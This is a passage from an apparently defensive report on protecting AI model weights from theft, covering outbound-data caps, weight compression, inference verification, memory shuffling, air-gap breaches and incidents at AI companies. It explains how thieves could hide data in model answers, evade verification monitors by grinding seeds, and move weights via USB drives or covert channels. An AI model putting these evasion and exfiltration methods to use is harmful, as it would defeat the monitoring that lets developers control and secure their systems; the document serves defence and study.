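The company can narrow this gap by sending less data out of the data centre. Greenblatt suggested keeping the model's working notes and rejected drafts inside, and putting researchers' computers next to the data centre so that most of their data does not have to leave.

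He also proposed compressing the answers with a weaker model that the company wouldn't much mind losing. An inner data centre holds the valuable weights, an outer one serves customers, and both have a copy of the weaker model, which predicts each next token of an answer. Using a technique called arithmetic coding, the inner data centre sends very few bits when the prediction is good and more when it is poor, and the outer one reconstructs the exact text by making the same predictions. This works because a weaker model can predict most of what a stronger model will write, but not its weights.

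Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured the compression ratios such methods achieve in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The table applies those ratios to a service that would otherwise send 1 terabyte a day, with the cap set exactly at the volume of compressed traffic.

| What leaves the inner data centre | Share of original size | Data per day | Shortest time to copy 1 terabyte | Shortest time if the thief compresses sixteenfold |
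|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed answers | 1 | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Answers coded with a small general model | 0.18 | 180 gigabytes | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| Answers coded with small models adapted to each topic | 0.09 | 90 gigabytes | 11 days | 17 hours |
| Shortened answers, then coded | 0.039 | 39 gigabytes | 26 days | 1.6 days |
| Ten yes-or-no replies per question | 0.004 or less | 4 gigabytes or less | 250 days or more | 16 days or more |

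The two coding methods in the second and third rows return the exact text, and the researchers tested them on real chatbot conversations. The main practical difficulty is that both copies of the weaker model must make identical predictions. Small differences in how chips round numbers can add up and garble the rest of an answer.

In the fourth row, the strong model first rewrites its answer as briefly as it can. The ratio in that row comes from competition maths problems, where choosing the most compressible answers lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were still clear or useful for learning.

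The last row comes from a method modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Anthropic's small model Haiku, running outside the protected area, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The stronger Opus, running inside, replies to each question with one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't need to be sent, because Opus can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones.

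This let Haiku solve 23 to 72% of the problems it had got wrong but Opus could solve on the easier tests, and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. However, Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its work. Using Opus's replies instead added at most about 9 percentage points across the eight tests. Opus also had the correct solutions when it replied, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. Rinberg doesn't consider the method ready for production, and the 250 days are still a hoped-for result.

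With the methods that work today, a large text service could extend the time needed to steal its model weights from one day to a week or two if the thief can't compress them, but a thief who can would still need less than a day.

### Whether a thief could use the whole connection

All the times in the last table assume that the thief takes over the entire connection. A reader of Rinberg's post objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. On this view, the risk depends on how far the cap exceeds ordinary traffic and how long an obvious attack can go on before someone stops it.

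The usual reply is that the figure is a worst case and easy to adjust. If a thief can realistically use only a tenth of the traffic, the theft takes ten times longer. The worst case also holds whatever method the thief uses.

The objection is right about failed requests, but spare capacity can also help a thief, and the company should assume a thief could use all of it. Suppose a service sends 1 terabyte on an average day and sets its daily cap at 2 terabytes to cope with busy evenings. A thief could take 1 terabyte of weights in a day without causing any customer's request to fail. A better rule would allow short bursts but limit the daily total to, say, 10% above what the company expects. The spare capacity would then be 100 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take ten days, or 15 hours with sixteenfold compression.

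An AI company can reduce the amount of data a thief can send out by allowing only messages that match a logged customer request. The thief then has to create fake requests or hide data in the answers to real ones. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could tamper with a large share of real answers for long, because customers would notice the odd wording.

Brown and colleagues account for the same doubt in their calculation. Their service sends 3 terabytes of text a day, of which the thief gets 600 megabytes, or 0.02%. If the thief could use all of it, the theft would take just over one day instead of 6,000. So the two calculations differ mainly in the share of the traffic a thief can use, and nobody has published a measurement of that share from a working service.

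Compressing the answers doesn't do much against a thief who hides data in natural-looking text. The text's unpredictability limits how much data it can hide, and good compression only shrinks the text to roughly that limit. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* removes most of the unpredictability. A separate server repeats a random sample of the answers with the same random numbers and checks that it gets the same words. The paper estimates that a thief avoiding detection could then use less than 0.5% of the traffic, so stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service sending a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days. Compressing the model sixteenfold would reduce that to about 12 days. The estimate assumes that the thief hasn't taken over the checking server and can't predict which answers it will check.

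### What fits under a strict cap

A cap of 250 kilobits a second could supply about 90,000 people with ten pages of text each per day, and a cap of 16 kilobits a second could supply nearly 6,000. Heavy users of coding agents need far more text. Based on Rinberg's figure for his colleagues, the looser cap would be enough for about 80 such researchers and the stricter one for about five. Compressing the text tenfold would raise those numbers to roughly 800 and 50.

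The caps are too low for sound and video. Two people listening to speech at ordinary quality would use up the looser cap, and a single video stream would need 20 times that cap.

A cap low enough to make a theft take a year therefore suits a model that a company keeps for its own research or offers as text to a limited group of customers. A public service that sends a terabyte a day to a hundred million users would still need more than 30 times that limit, even with the best exact compression. Such a service can use a looser cap to make a theft take days instead of minutes, which helps if its security team can find an intruder and cut the connection in that time.

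Rinberg and colleagues suggest that companies could also give the most capable model the strictest cap and let weaker models generate most of the text. This makes sense only if theft of the weaker models would do much less harm.

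## Laboratory experiments on getting weights past a restricted network

The times in the last section depend heavily on how far a thief can shrink a model's weights and how much hidden data the model's answers can carry. Researchers have tested both on small models. They have also studied ways around the network limit, such as reading the weights straight from a chip's memory.

Most of these experiments assume that the thief has already broken in, because outsiders can learn little about a model's weights by asking it questions. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, which is far simpler than a language model, using only a public interface. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a language model, but a large model has dozens of layers. Outsiders can also use a model's answers to train another model, a method called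 distillation, but this produces a different and usually weaker model.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies already compress their models, typically by a factor of up to four, to make them cheaper to run. A thief can spend time repairing a model after stealing it, so Brown and colleagues looked for a method that compresses models much further and then undoes the damage by retraining.

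The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and sorts similar groups into clusters. The file stores the cluster number for each group and a shared table of typical values for every cluster. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To rebuild the model, the thief looks up the values in the table and trains the result on ordinary text, then on examples of instructions and answers.

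The researchers tried this on two sizes of Qwen2, an openly available language model. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they tested AQLM, an existing compression method designed for running models efficiently.

| Model and retraining | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score | MMLU score with AQLM |
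|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, 50 million tokens | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | about 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The paper's table is easy to misread because the rows labeled "low compression" have the fewest bits per parameter, so they are the most compressed.

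Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Their best evidence is the small model at 1.15 bits per parameter, which lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. They gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. But 1.15 bits is a 14-fold reduction, slightly short of 16. The MMLU score also does not reflect all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the average probability that the rebuilt model gave to the correct next token was about a third lower than the original's.

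The larger model lost far more. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, well below the small model's score before compression. A loss that large is hard to describe as a minimal trade-off. Going by these results, a thief would do better to steal the small model at 1.15 bits (about 220 megabytes) than the large one at 1.5 bits (1.3 gigabytes). At the two milder compression settings, the new method did about as well as AQLM.

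One possible reason is the retraining budget. The larger model got only 50 million tokens, about 90 times fewer per parameter than the small one. It might have recovered with more retraining, but the researchers didn't test this.

Whether the repair budget grows with model size matters a lot for the largest models. If a billion tokens are enough to repair a model of any size, repair will always take little compute compared with the original training. If the budget has to grow with the number of parameters, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would need about 1.2 trillion tokens. That is about a sixth of the 7 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2, and each token would take far more compute to process in such a large model. The thief would need the resources for a serious training run, which a criminal gang probably doesn't have.

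Brown and colleagues report that it might be possible to compress the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 160-fold, from 140 gigabytes to less than 1. They lacked the computing resources to run the compressed model on any task, so they measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. A small difference doesn't show that the model still works. If most weights are close to zero, replacing every weight with zero also gives a small average error, but the model is useless. The researchers did find that errors shrank as models grew within another family, Pythia, which gives some reason to think that large models compress more easily. Settling this would require testing a large model, rebuilt from compressed weights, on real tasks.

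The earlier calculation for a model like GPT-4 assumed that the thief could shrink the weights to 1/32 of their size, or half a bit per parameter. The closest setting in the experiments was 0.58 bits, at which the small model lost 8 points. If large models behave like small ones, the 83% chance of success is therefore a chance of stealing a noticeably damaged model. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to compress the weights on the hacked servers, and the company might notice its use.

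These results should give companies little comfort, because a small research team got them with a limited budget and a state could probably do better. However, MMLU tests knowledge, so a score on it is weak evidence of whether a rebuilt model could still carry out hours of programming or research, which may be the main reason to steal a leading model. Sixteen-fold compression seems a reasonable assumption for planning a cap on outbound data, though it remains a guess for large models.

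### Changing or marking the weights

If compression helps thieves, a company could try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for rows of weights that vary together, a pattern that compression exploits. This made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress, and the results were noisy. Even a 10% larger file would lengthen a 188-day theft by less than three weeks.

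A company could also keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. One part of a language model, called attention, uses two tables of weights, *W*<sub>Q</sub> and *W*<sub>K</sub>, whose effect on the answers depends only on the product *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>K</sub>. The company can pick any invertible matrix *O*, replace *W*<sub>K</sub> with *OW*<sub>K</sub>, and replace *W*<sub>Q</sub> with *O*⁻ᵀ*W*<sub>Q</sub>. The new product is

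(*O*⁻ᵀ*W*<sub>Q</sub>)ᵀ(*OW*<sub>K</sub>) = *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*O*⁻¹*OW*<sub>K</sub> = *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>K</sub>

so the model behaves exactly as before. If the company does this at regular intervals, a thief who copies the weights slowly ends up with pieces that don't fit together. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in 2023.

Shlegeris also described a way around the defence, and Brown and colleagues tested part of it. The product stays the same after every change, so a thief can use it to convert pieces from different times into a common form. The researchers got one converted layer working again with only tens of training steps. Restoring the whole model was much harder, so they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Still, they concluded that the defence isn't sufficient by itself. They also tried adding random noise to the weights. The noise raised the error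 in the thief's conversion by nearly 50%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 6%. They expected a skilled thief to filter it out.

They were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a particular copy was in use. If a stolen copy turns up, the company can use the mark to work out which server it came from. The mark is a 128-bit message spread over many weights, with an error-correcting code to repair damage. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. After ordinary retraining on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

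The researchers tested only one layer and didn't try to remove the watermark. They also don't report whether it survives their own compression method, which discards more than 90% of the bits at its stronger settings and then retrains the small model on about 800 times as many tokens. A thief who compresses the weights to get them past a cap might therefore erase the watermark unintentionally.

A watermark also doesn't stop the weights from leaving the network. The company can read it only after getting hold of the stolen weights, which is plausible if someone publishes them or the police seize a disk. A state that runs the model in secret would never give the company that chance. Watermarks still take little enough effort to be worth adding, mainly because they could help a company find out how a public leak happened.

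### Repeating answers to find hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues have a separate server regenerate some of a model's answers to catch data hidden in them, a method they call inference verification.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Running the same model again with the same question and seed should therefore produce the same tokens. If a thief has changed some tokens in the original answer to encode data, the repeated answer won't match it.

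Honest answers don't always match either. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are and how they group customers' requests, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. When the researchers sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question with the same seed 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the answers had two different continuations, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters themselves, only 0.2% of points had more than one. The checking server has to tolerate these differences, and a careful thief can hide data in them.

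The design has a gateway that logs every question, answer and seed. The checking server takes a random sample from the log and estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and normal rounding errors. It then sorts the tokens into three classes:

- A token is safe if it was likely enough.
- A token is suspicious if it was unlikely but still among the model's top few choices (the top eight in the main test).
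- A token is dangerous if it was unlikely and also outside those top choices.

This also limits how much data a thief can hide. If *k* different tokens would pass at some point in the text, choosing between them conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. That is 0 bits if only one token would pass and 3 bits if eight would, compared with about 16 for a free choice from the model's whole vocabulary. Adding up these limits gives an upper limit on the hidden data that holds however the thief hides it, provided that the system's security assumptions hold.

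Rinberg and colleagues calculated this worst case from honest answers to 500 real chatbot prompts, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The last section's limit of 0.5% of the traffic comes from the largest of these models. It slows a theft 200-fold only if the thief could otherwise use all of the traffic. In the calculation for a model like GPT-4, the thief could hide data in only 10% of the text sent to accounts the thief controls. Reducing that share to 0.5% slows the theft about 20-fold, from 188 days to about ten years, and lowers the chance of success from 83% to about 2%.

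The paper gives two different false alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. These rates are per token, so an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at 1%, while only one answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%. At either rate, a security team can't investigate every flagged token and has to look for patterns across many answers.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence because they didn't want to assume how a thief would spread the data. A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), offers one method. It first measures how often whole answers fail to match on traffic known to be honest. It then keeps a running score, called an e-process, that rises when mismatches become more common than that. If the score starts at 1 and the traffic is honest,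 the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. A patient thief therefore can't rely on each answer looking normal by itself.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models against two attacks, including one that hides data only where two tokens are almost equally likely. The guarantee about false alarms depends on legitimate traffic remaining similar to the traffic used for calibration. A company that changes its chips or software would probably have to recalibrate.

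### What checking costs and what it relies on

Checking an answer takes less computing power than writing one, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished answer in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that reading is three to five times as efficient for short texts, and more for long ones. If a company checked 1% of its answers, that would add roughly 0.2 to 0.3% to the computing it uses to write answers. The researchers didn't measure the cost in money, and this estimate leaves out the separate secure servers and the storage of every conversation.

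A company may need to check only a small sample of its model's answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A thief could use far fewer answers, but the theft would then be very slow. If a service sends a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte answers, a thief who fills one answer in a million with stolen data gets 1 megabyte a day and needs more than 2,700 years to copy a terabyte. The company can therefore tolerate missing very slow thefts. It may still fail to recognise a sampled answer as suspicious, however, so it has to combine weak evidence from many answers.

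Meeting the security assumptions is harder than paying for the computing. The company must protect the checking server, its choice of answers, the log and the seeds from the thief. Someone who can try many seeds may find one that makes the model itself generate the desired message, and every token will then pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checking server on a separate, simpler system, possibly with almost no network connection. The checking server is easier to protect this way than the main servers because it can be slow and has very little to send out.

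Results could well be worse in a working service than in the laboratory. The large gap between GPT-4o mini and the researchers' own copy of Llama suggests that busy commercial systems produce more mismatches without any tampering, which give a thief more room to hide data. Many services also speed up their models by letting a smaller one draft the text, and some versions of this technique allow more than one acceptable token, but the researchers tested only ordinary generation. Their method got slightly worse with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, which are still much shorter than the material people now give to coding agents.

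Despite these weaknesses, inference verification looks more promising than changing the weights, because its limit on hidden data doesn't depend on guessing the thief's encoding. It also makes an existing cap on outbound data more effective without slowing customers down, unless the company holds answers back until the server has checked them.

### Reading the weights from a chip's memory

Someone with access to the hardware may be able to steal the weights without using the company's network. A technician could attach a device to the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, and another machine in the same data centre might be able to read the accelerator's memory. The weights are unencrypted in that memory, even on current NVIDIA accelerators with confidential computing, which restricts who can read the memory but doesn't encrypt it. Software also tends to store the weights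 in long, regular blocks, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each number belongs in the model.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes software that breaks up the regular layout of a model's weights in an accelerator's memory. It loads the layers in random order and scatters each layer's data around the memory in 2-megabyte blocks. The accelerator keeps a private map of where everything is, so the model runs normally. The software can also fill the connection to the main processor with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy the memory through it.

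The researchers first tried to steal models without CloakLM. They assumed the thief knew the model's design and had one correct question and answer to check the result against. In about eight hours, they put 11 gigabytes of weights back in order. With CloakLM on, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM's extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which is still a small obstacle for someone who can tap the hardware unnoticed.

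The researchers didn't have the equipment to tap a real connection, so they simulated this attack on a small image classifier. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between its two categories. This simulation is much weaker evidence about large language models than the memory test.

The protection adds little delay. Each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and the researchers found no measurable delay in answers when shuffles were at least about a thousand steps apart. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds to that of a model with 30 billion. By comparison, Jain and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential computing at 10 to 20%.

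The CloakLM paper presents the method as a way to make theft harder and doesn't claim that it keeps the weights secret. Someone who takes over the server's software can read the map and undo the shuffling. CloakLM therefore doesn't protect against the thief in the experiments on compression and hidden data, who already controls the server. It is aimed at people near the machine who don't control it, such as a cloud company's technicians.

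The shuffling has so far worked against known attacks that rely on a regular layout. A thief who expected it might instead look for patterns in the weights themselves, since each 2-megabyte block holds about a million of them at 16 bits each. The researchers acknowledge that determined attackers may eventually find a way around their defences. They say they aim to make reconstruction as expensive as training an equivalent model, but an eight-hour test can't show that they have achieved this.

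### Why encryption keys become the target

A machine with no network connection can still leak data through a covert channel, a path that was never meant to carry data. For example, software could vary the machine's power use so that a nearby receiver picks up changes in heat or radio emissions. In experiments on covert channels, researchers normally install the sending software themselves and place the receiver within range. They can measure the data rate and the distance, but not how likely a thief would be to get the software and the receiver into a guarded building.

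The data rate of such a channel largely determines what an attacker can steal through it. The table compares a terabyte of weights with a 256-bit encryption key at three assumed rates.

| Rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 1 terabyte compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a second | About 4 minutes | 250,000 years | 16,000 years |
| 1,000 bits a second | About a quarter of a second | 250 years | 16 years |
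| 1 million bits a second | Less than a thousandth of a second | 93 days | 6 days |

At 1,000 bits a second, the size of the weights protects them almost completely, since a thief would need 19 months to extract them even with the untested 160-fold compression. Size doesn't protect a key, which is only 32 bytes. It could leave through a very slow channel, or an employee could write it on a piece of paper.

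Companies keep encrypted copies of their weights in places less well guarded than the main servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who breaks into a backup service, copies the encrypted weights, and then needs only the key from the main system. A cap on that system's outbound data wouldn't help, since even 10 gigabytes a day is enough room for 300 million keys. The same problem applies to the encrypted disks that couriers would carry between sites under the draft SL5 standard.

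Rinberg and colleagues recommend keeping encryption keys in protected hardware, restricting and logging the recovery of backups, and changing the keys when weights move between systems. Changing a key protects only copies made afterwards, because the old key still opens any encrypted file that a thief already has. Companies therefore need to make as few encrypted copies as possible and guard them almost as carefully as unencrypted ones.

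RAND recommends keeping the decryption key in a chip that never releases it, so that a thief can't steal it. If an ordinary server decrypts the weights instead, a thief who controls that server can copy the decrypted weights without the key. But the thief then has to move terabytes out of the building, which the cap on outbound data makes harder.

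## Case reports: breaches of isolated networks and losses at AI companies

Covert-channel experiments start with software already installed on the isolated machine. In the known attacks, people carried the attackers' software in on USB drives.

### Breaches of air-gapped networks

The most famous example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and later traced an early version to at least 2007, so it probably went unnoticed for about three years. The worm could reach isolated computers on USB drives, using a Windows flaw that let it run without any action by the user.

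Stuxnet's makers wanted to break machines, so they had to get a program of about half a megabyte onto an isolated network but didn't need to bring anything large out. A 2-terabyte model is about four million times the size of that program. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that a state can get malware onto an isolated network, but weak evidence that it could steal model weights from one. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a paper on attacks against air-gapped networks, also treats getting data out to the internet as the harder problem.

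ESET, a Slovak security company, investigated a group called GoldenJackal that targets governments and diplomats. The group attacked air-gapped computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected its tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. It then repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024 with a new set of tools. ESET couldn't tie the group to a particular state.

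In the embassy attack, the group first infected a computer with an internet connection, though ESET doesn't know how. Malware on that computer copied itself, probably disguised as a folder, to any USB drive plugged into it. An employee who took the drive to an air-gapped computer and clicked on the folder would have installed the malware there. The malware then wrote a description of the isolated computer onto the drive. When someone plugged the drive back into the connected computer, the malware there sent the description to the attackers and downloaded more programs for the drive to carry back to the isolated computer.

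The drive also carried stolen files out, and another program uploaded them. ESET never found the component that copied the files onto the drive and doesn't say how much the group took. The air gap slowed the attackers down because every exchange had to wait for an employee to carry the drive back and forth.

The evidence is even less complete for Ramsay, another espionage program. It collected Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder, according to a news report that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Ramsay Malware*. ESET couldn't work out how the spies retrieved the files from air-gapped machines.

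ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks at the time, covering about 15 years. All of them used USB drives, attacked Windows computers, and were built for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage. About half could only bring data out, so the attackers had no way to send new commands to the isolated machine. Some needed an accomplice on site to plug in the drive. Several were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

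ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used heat, radio emissions or any similar covert channel. It advises defenders to deal with USB drives before such methods. This seems right for AI companies too, because a drive can move weights far faster than any of the covert channels in the last section.

The study can't show how often air gaps fail, because it covers only attacks that someone discovered. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' machines, and air-gapped machines don't send any. Three of the 17 toolkits are known only from leaked documents. ESET also counted only malware with its own means of communicating across the gap, so an employee who copied files to a disk wouldn't appear in the study.

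### Whether a USB drive could carry the weights

No one in these cases is known to have taken anything as large as the weights of a leading model. The spies wanted documents, which are small. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods, lists several other groups and programs that copied files from isolated machines to USB drives, but it doesn't give the amounts of data.

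The size of the weights would be less of an obstacle if the person carrying the drive were in on the theft. An insider with access to the files could copy a 2-terabyte model in about five and a half hours, assuming the drive writes 100 megabytes a second, and the model would fit on a portable disk that anyone can buy.

An employee who doesn't know about the malware might leave the drive in for only five minutes at a time, long enough to copy 30 gigabytes. The theft would then take 67 visits, or five if the thief could compress the weights sixteenfold. The employee might well notice that the drive was always full. These figures assume that the employee can plug the drive into a machine with access to the weights, which a well-run weight enclave shouldn't allow.

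For this reason, RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month covers disks as well as network traffic. At that rate, copying out an uncompressed 2-terabyte model would take 40 months. If a company limits only its network traffic, attackers can still move data out on disks, a route they are known to use.

All the known toolkits attacked Windows, but that may only be because embassies and ministries use it on their desktop computers. AI companies, whose servers mostly run Linux, shouldn't find this reassuring.

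### Losses at AI companies

Most of AI companies' losses so far didn't involve breaking into an isolated network. The table gives an assessment of whether isolation would have prevented each loss, and includes GoldenJackal for comparison. "Isolation" here means a tight cap and a list of approved destinations around the lost material, or an air gap where that would have been practical.

| What was lost | How it got out | Effect of network isolation |
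|---|---|---|
| Files on air-gapped government computers, 2019–2024 | USB drives that employees carried | Slowed it |
| Weights of Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone posted files that Meta had shared with approved researchers | No difference |
| Google's chip and data-centre secrets, 2022–2023 | An employee uploaded them to a personal cloud account | Would have slowed it |
| Details of OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023, and access to OpenAI's code, 2026 | Outsiders broke in over the internet | Would have stopped it for anything kept offline |
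| Conversations in OpenAI meetings, 2026 (alleged) | A hidden recorder | No difference |
| Abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (alleged) | The models' answers to users | No difference while the public can use the models |

LLaMA is the only case in the table in which model weights leaked. In February 2023 Meta announced that it would share the model with academic, government and industry researchers, approving each request individually. Within weeks, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the model. Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and said some people had tried to get around the approval process.

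The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A limit on Meta's outbound traffic wouldn't have helped, because Meta had approved the downloads. After that, the security of the weights depended on every recipient protecting their copy. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but BitTorrent has no central copy to remove.

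Meta could have prevented the leak by running the model on its own servers and letting researchers send it questions, though this would have made the model harder for them to study or modify. A forensic watermark, different for each recipient, might have shown whose copy leaked, and the risk of being identified might have made recipients more careful.

### Employees who take secrets

The Google case shows that an employee can steal valuable AI secrets without taking model weights. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department announcement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal Proprietary AI Technology*. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that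 coordinates thousands of them, and its networking hardware. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

A cap on outbound data would hardly have affected him. Even if the files averaged 5 megabytes, they would have totaled only 5 gigabytes, and he had a year to take them. A cap that makes stealing a 1-terabyte model take a year would still let 5 gigabytes out in about two days.

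Blocking outbound traffic by default might have done more, but Ding sent the documents to Google's own cloud service, which a Google firewall could easily have allowed. To stop him, the rule would have had to distinguish his personal account from the company's accounts. Even then, he could have photographed the documents page by page, though this would have taken longer and carried more risk of discovery.

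On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, put it there and had no authority to use the room. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications.

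The device's parts cost $24 on Amazon, and investigators recovered no files from its memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors later said they had found on his personal computer dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Those made before 28 September must have come from an earlier installation or another device. Prosecutors also said he had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings and appeared to have uploaded at least some of the audio to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

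The evidence that Alfozan was spying is much weaker than the evidence that he was recording, although some officials presented his arrest as a matter of national security. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November they weren't aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Prosecutors also said his computer contained trade-secret material. A judge ordered his release on bail on 24 November, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

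OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer accused of secretly recording its meetings improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, isolating the weights did not protect the secrets he recorded, because people discussed them aloud. Prosecutors say the recordings total more than 160 hours, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. At an ordinary speaking pace, a transcript of all of them would be about 9 megabytes.

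The draft SL5 standard bans microphones in red zones to prevent this kind of loss. A ban won't stop someone from bringing in a thumb-sized recorder, so a company also has to search its rooms. OpenAI's staff found the device during a routine check.

These cases would probably not surprise the specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. Those specialists rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible ways for attackers of every class, including amateurs, to obtain research secrets.

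### Intruders who reached chats and code

Outsiders have also broken into AI companies over the internet. In 2023, someone hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, an office messaging service. The public learned of the break-in a year later from the press.

A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express describes two more intrusions in 2026. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They gained access to some internal systems, including the repository holding most of OpenAI's code. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts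 and basic user account records, which sounds much less serious.

A network with no internet connection would have kept these intruders away from any messages and code stored on it. But employees use chat and code all day, often from home, so moving everything offline would change how the whole company works. A company could instead move only its most sensitive projects. Compartmentalizing access would also limit the damage from a stolen account, because the account would open fewer projects. According to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone there with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

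Nobody has reported that the intruders reached weights in any of these three cases. OpenAI says it doesn't keep weights in the repository that Hacktron reached, so segmentation may have worked as intended. But the Hacktron team shared its findings with OpenAI, and researchers who want to show that a breach is possible can stop much earlier than a thief would. A hostile intruder could have used the code to learn where the weights were and which employees had access to them. These cases are therefore only weak evidence that the barriers around the weights would hold.

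### Distillation through the front door

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (which handles cyber defence), warned of large distillation campaigns by six China-based AI companies. The companies targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

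Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China has rejected claims that its developers used distillation unfairly. In July 2026, a White House official said the government had evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot had improperly accessed American models to build its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against other companies, but they compete with the companies they accuse. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of a model's ability came from distillation, because a developer can combine copied answers with its own research and data.

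Egress limits don't prevent distillation, because the data leaves in answers that the company means to send. For example, ten million 2-kilobyte answers total 20 gigabytes, which is 2% of one day's output for a service that sends a terabyte a day. Spread over months and thousands of accounts, they would barely change the measured traffic.

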